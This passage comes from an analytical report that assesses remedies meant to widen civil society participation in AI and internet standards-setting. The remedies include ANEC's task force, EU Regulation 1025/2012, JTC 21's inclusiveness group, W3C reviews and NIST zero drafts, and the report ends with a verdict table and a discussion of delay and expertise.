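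Remote attendance probably matters more. It accounted for about 2,000 registrations in 2025 and has probably raised the total, though it has done little for most of Latin America and the Caribbean. In the IETF's 2025 survey, concerns about access and inclusion came up most among people who only follow its work or take part occasionally, though only 241 respondents answered the question. Cheap online attendance should help these people most.

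Travel grants have the clearest effect on who attends. Without them, as few as seven of the 25 Brazilians at the Montreal meeting in November 2025 might have attended, though some of the others could have found the money elsewhere. It is less clear whether people keep coming once a grant ends.

A travel grant also covers only a week or so, while a standard can take years. Between meetings, the recipient still has to find time to read drafts and answer emails. The attendance figures don't measure whether funded participants changed any drafts, let alone products.

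### ANEC's task force

ANEC, the European consumer body, tried to train more people to work on standards. In February 2025 it created an AI task force with money from the philanthropic European AI & Society Fund. ANEC does not give the amount. The task force had nine consumer experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April for training and talks with staff from the Commission's AI Office and from CEN and CENELEC.

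That June, ETUC described a plan for the task force's members to become active in their national mirror committees and help ANEC's existing experts draft comments. The committees are a sensible place for them because the national bodies hold the votes, but nine people are very few for this job. The British mirror committee had two civil society members out of 89, and one more would have raised civil society's share from 2.2% to 3.3%. CEN and CENELEC also have members in 26 countries that the task force didn't cover.

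On 3 October 2025, ANEC ran a training session and presented a checklist for judging whether a draft standard protects fundamental rights, which civil society groups were meant to use when commenting during the Public Enquiry. Less than two weeks later, CEN and CENELEC adopted the speed-up measures, which can leave Enquiry comments for the next version of a standard. The Enquiry on the quality management standard stayed open until 22 January 2026, according to ETUC. The people ANEC had trained could therefore still comment, but perhaps too late to change the first version.

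ANEC has not reported how many of the nine joined a mirror committee. Anyone with both texts could check whether the published quality management standard meets more points on ANEC's checklist than the Enquiry draft did. Even if it does, that would not show that ANEC's people caused the improvement, since others may have sent the same comments.

ANEC advises groups without an AI specialist on staff to hire one on contract. A contractor can argue in technical terms from the first meeting, which a newly trained volunteer usually can't. But the group loses the contractor's knowledge when the money runs out.

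### Guaranteed access under Regulation 1025/2012

ANEC can place its own experts because EU Regulation 1025/2012 requires the European standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" effective participation by consumer, worker, environmental and small-business groups. ETUC, ECOS and Small Business Standards have their places under the same law. ECOS's *Mapping, analysis and recommendations for greater civil society inclusion in standardisation* (2025) explains that all four can join any technical committee or working group of CEN and CENELEC without applying. They are observers in the committees, but in the working groups, where experts write the text, they have the same rights as any other expert.

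The European Commission told the Ombudsman that each year it gives an average of €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC in operating grants, and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards for specific projects. The total of about €4.2 million has to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, from toys to lifts to AI, as well as policy work and publicity.

This remedy changed who took part. Funding grew between 2015 and 2023, and so did the four organisations' participation in technical groups, according to the Commission's own evaluation. The workload also grew because more laws relied on standards, so it's hard to say whether their share of the discussion rose. The grants seem to keep the four involved. ANEC (2025) quotes another Commission evaluation as saying that they depend on EU funding to remain active.

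There is less evidence that these remedies changed the text of standards. Small Business Standards convenes an important working group in JTC 21, but ETUC's representative recalled getting only a footnote into one standard. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) training event, ETUC called its right to give an opinion on a standard "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and said it rarely used that right.

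According to the same slides, a lack of votes is hard to make up for because an organisation without one has to persuade the national bodies, and ETUC doesn't have 34 experts, one for each member of CEN and CENELEC. If each expert cost €125,000 a year (an invented figure), all 34 would cost €4.25 million, slightly more than the EU gives all four organisations for everything they do.

National bodies don't always make this persuasion easy. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) reports a survey that 14 member states answered. Eight had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part, and only four had one for all of these groups. At a hearing of the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, an adviser from the European Trade Union Confederation said that the fees for joining standards bodies keep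 non-commercial organisations out.

The guarantee is weakest when the drafting happens outside Europe. ECOS and its co-authors, who include CEN and CENELEC, found that about 40% of the standards cited in support of EU law are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC texts. The agreements that bring these texts into Europe are private, so the Regulation's rules on participation don't apply to them. To take part directly in ISO or IEC, a European consumer group must apply to each committee separately and win a vote, and it can then comment but not vote. By ISO's count, consumer interests make up less than 1% of the stakeholders in its technical bodies.

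### The campaign to strengthen the Regulation

ANEC and BEUC's *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) argues that the Regulation has produced access but not effective participation. (BEUC is the umbrella group for European consumer organisations.) They want civil society groups to take part in national bodies for free, perhaps supported by a common fund that industry pays into. They also want these groups to have the right to chair technical committees and automatic places on international committees whose texts Europe will use. Under their proposal, the Commission could name further civil society groups in each request for a standard, and those groups would get direct access as long as they contributed.

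Their most ambitious idea is a Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission. It would check how a committee wrote a standard as well as the standard's content, and could give a negative assessment if one company had too much influence on the discussion. This would give companies a reason to care about balance, since an unbalanced committee might produce a standard with no legal effect. But the board would need to know whom the experts work for, and the platform that Commission officials use to follow JTC 21 doesn't include that information. The board could also hold back a good standard because of who wrote it.

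The campaign has at least coincided with a proposed new law. 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note, dates the Commission's proposal to repeal and replace the Regulation to 6 October 2026. Writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes openness in computing, Adach welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). Small firms were less satisfied, although the proposal's stated aims include wider participation for them. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with two other business groups on 3 December, supports the objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

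According to The Brussels Times, the proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute and allow wider use of outside technical specifications. That could bring in work from open bodies such as the IETF, but it could also move decisions to organisations where consumer and worker groups have no guaranteed seat, unless the final law extends the guarantee.

### JTC 21's inclusiveness group

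ETUC and Small Business Standards got JTC 21 to create a task group on inclusiveness in January 2023. The group meets monthly and has a chair from ETUC and, more recently, a co-chair from ANEC. A few industry representatives and Commission officials also attend. Its main product is a newsletter that explains in fairly plain language what the European and international AI committees are doing.

The newsletter's readership grew quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Inclusiveness as a common objective in AI standardization* reported more than 100 subscribers in July 2024, six months after the first issue. ETUC was sending it to more than 250 people by February 2025, and CEN and CENELEC reported about 500 a year later. These figures are some of the best before-and-after evidence for any remedy here, but they only count readers and don't distinguish company lobbyists from disability campaigners.

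JTC 21 has also grown, with more than 160 people at its plenary in May 2025 and about 200 registered for the one in November. These totals don't show who the newcomers were. Registrations may exceed attendance, and the meetings were in different cities.

To measure diversity, the task group asked JTC 21's experts in March 2025 about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. ETUC (2025) said the answers would be compared with plenary attendance to track changes. The survey came more than two years after the group started, so there is no earlier survey to compare it with. The results and the measures the group proposed in response are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee adopted any of the measures.

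The group probably had its most direct contact with the drafting on 22 April 2025, when it and the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, held an online workshop for invited civil society groups. The editors of the risk management standard presented its structure and heard views from people outside the committee, months before any Public Enquiry. Nobody has published a list of what the participants asked for or what the editors changed.

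### Reviews of accessibility, privacy and human rights

Before a W3C specification can advance towards becoming a standard, its working group has to show that people outside the group have reviewed it widely. W3C directs groups to ask its specialists in accessibility, privacy, security and internationalisation for reviews, so they don't depend entirely on the right specialist turning up. A small charity that can't follow dozens of groups could send one person to a specialist review group, which sees drafts from all of them. But companies can send people to the review groups too, and firms in W3C's advertising groups often have.

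A review can still miss a problem. W3C's Battery Status specification let websites read a device's battery level without asking the user, so that they could, for example, save work before the power ran out. W3C wrote in the 2012 specification that this had "minimal impact on privacy". In 2015 security researchers showed that websites could use precise battery readings to recognise the same device for a short time. W3C later changed the specification to discourage precise readings. Mozilla removed websites' access to the feature in Firefox, while Google kept it in Chrome.

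Both the text and one browser's default changed in this case, but independent researchers supplied the crucial evidence after W3C had published its reassurance. W3C has since made its privacy reviews more systematic, with a standard questionnaire for authors. One case doesn't show how often the reviews succeed. To find out, researchers could count reviewers' objections, check how many changed the normative text, and then look for the same changes in browsers.

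The IETF's closest equivalent for human rights is voluntary. RFC 8280, which Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath wrote for a related research group in 2017, lists questions for protocol authors, such as whether people could use the protocol anonymously, whether it would make censorship easier, and whether it would work for disabled people. The document isn't an IETF standard, and an author can publish a protocol without answering any of the questions.

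The research group published a revised version, RFC 9620, in 2024. It describes how to review a draft and warns that reviews in the last stages are less likely to bring significant changes. The revision is evidence that people were still working with the questions, but not that the questions altered any protocol. Such an effect is hard to establish. In AIPREF, for example, several groups wanted the same changes for different reasons. A fair test would compare reviewed drafts with similar unreviewed ones.

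### Free access after the 2024 ruling

On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to disclose four harmonised standards, three of them on toys, to two non-profits that had requested them. Standards bodies had treated harmonised standards as copyrighted products, and the Commission published only the standards' reference numbers. The Court reasoned that these standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read the law.

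The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential. The European Ombudsman pointed out, however, that the Court had left this question open. On the Commission's reading, the ruling covered no AI Act standard until October 2026, when the Official Journal published the reference to EN 18286.

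Reading a finished standard can help a consumer group show that a product falls short of the standard its maker claims to follow, or prepare for the next revision, but by then it is too late to change the current version. Access to drafts would help more. ANEC and BEUC point out that copyright prevents a sympathetic expert from sending a working draft to an outside group for its opinion, so the expert can only ask specific questions.

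Free access costs the national bodies money because part of their income comes from selling standards. Campaigners seem to have taken this into account. In 2024 ANEC and BEUC wanted finished standards to be "freely accessible", while ANEC's factsheet *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation* asks for controlled, read-only access in every EU language. Openness also has limits as a remedy for skewed participation. The IETF has always made its standards, drafts and mailing lists available for free, yet corporate employees make up nearly two-thirds of its community, according to its 2025 survey.

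### NIST's zero drafts

The US standards agency NIST is trying to let outsiders contribute before a standards committee starts work. Under a pilot begun in 2025, NIST collects public comments on a topic, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics included how to document AI models and datasets and how to test AI systems. NIST published an outline on testing in July 2025 and took comments until September.

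Commenting on an early draft is attractive because early wording tends to last. Anyone can comment without joining a national body or paying a fee, and a good suggestion could be in the text before the committee first meets. But commenters choose themselves, as they do on OpenAI's feedback form, and NIST decides which suggestions to use. Once a committee takes over the draft, its members can remove anything they dislike, possibly in private.

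International standards usually take years, so it is too early to expect any effect on products. NIST could make the pilot much easier to judge by numbering the public suggestions it accepts and reporting which ones remain in the published standard.

### The verdicts

| Remedy | Cost and scale | Changed who took part? | Changed the text? | Changed the shipped default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF waivers and remote attendance | Waiver worth up to $390 a meeting; about 2,000 remote registrations in 2025 | Probably more people overall; effect of waivers not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
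| Travel grants to the IETF | 18 of 25 Brazilians at one 2025 meeting | Yes, at least while the money lasts | Not measured | Not measured |
| ANEC's task force | Nine people in 2025; amount of grant not stated | Nine people trained; seats gained not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Regulation 1025/2012 | About €4.2 million a year, for all subjects | Yes | A little, by one participant's account | Not measured |
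| JTC 21's inclusiveness group | Monthly meetings since 2023; about 500 newsletter subscribers | More readers; change in committee not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| W3C reviews | Reviewers' time, on every proposed standard | Brings in specialist reviewers; their mix not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| RFC 8280 | Free and voluntary, since 2017 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
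| Free access after the 2024 ruling | Lost sales for national bodies; first AI Act standard covered in October 2026 | Not measured | No, because the text is already final | Not measured |
| NIST's zero drafts | Free to comment; pilot since 2025 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

A remedy whose effect was "not measured" may still have worked. A travel grant may well have paid for someone who fixed a dangerous clause, but an attendance list wouldn't show it. The organisations running these schemes can easily count grants and subscribers, whereas tracing a clause into a product takes years and access to several companies. The best-documented case of a civil society group influencing a text is probably WITNESS, which joined C2PA at the start.

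### Delay, token seats and expertise

Wider participation must slow the work to some extent, as its critics say. The working group on risk management had more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. If each took 15 minutes to discuss (an invented figure), the group would need more than 100 hours of meetings. But outsiders can't tell how many of the requests came from consumer groups and how many from companies.

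Some of the delay clearly has other causes. ANEC (2025) blamed the late AI standards on the difficulty of the subject, inefficient management, and confusion about how to draft a standard. ANEC has an interest in not blaming itself, but older figures support its point about drafting. ANEC and BEUC cite a Commission report covering 2016 to 2020, in which only 27.58% of the assessments of draft harmonised standards were positive. The rest were negative mainly because the drafts didn't fit EU law. Industry supplied most of the experts who wrote them. Someone who knows the law might save such a committee more time than they take up.

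Speed matters because companies need to know how to comply, and people go without a protection while it is delayed. ANEC accepts this, but in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* it insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. Speed and inclusiveness did conflict in JTC 21's small drafting groups of "already-active experts". The committee could have limited the damage by reserving a place in each group for a consumer or worker representative.

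A more serious worry is that including an organisation without giving it power makes the result look fairer than it is. When the Ombudsman asked about inclusiveness in JTC 21, the Commission pointed to the four funded organisations, the task group and its newsletter. The Ombudsman later closed the case without finding maladministration. The remedies have therefore helped officials defend the process, but the public still can't see whether they changed the wording of any standard.

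A consumer group that refused to take part for this reason would lose its chance to hear about a bad clause early. It would do better to stay and ask for a public record of its comments and the committee's answers. If the committee rejected nearly all of its comments without good reasons, the group could show the record to the Commission before the standard gained legal effect.

Newcomers may also lack expertise. Someone who has never read a standard can waste a meeting on a point the group settled a year ago, and training takes time that experienced members could spend on the draft. Even at the IETF, where everything is public, new participants rate the complexity of the process as a serious obstacle. But a committee on AI and fundamental rights needs several kinds of expertise, and an engineer who can measure bias in a recruitment program may know little about discrimination law. The editors'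 workshop in April 2025 suggests a way to combine them with little effort. The editors explained the draft, and the civil society groups could describe the harms they knew about without first learning how to write a standard.
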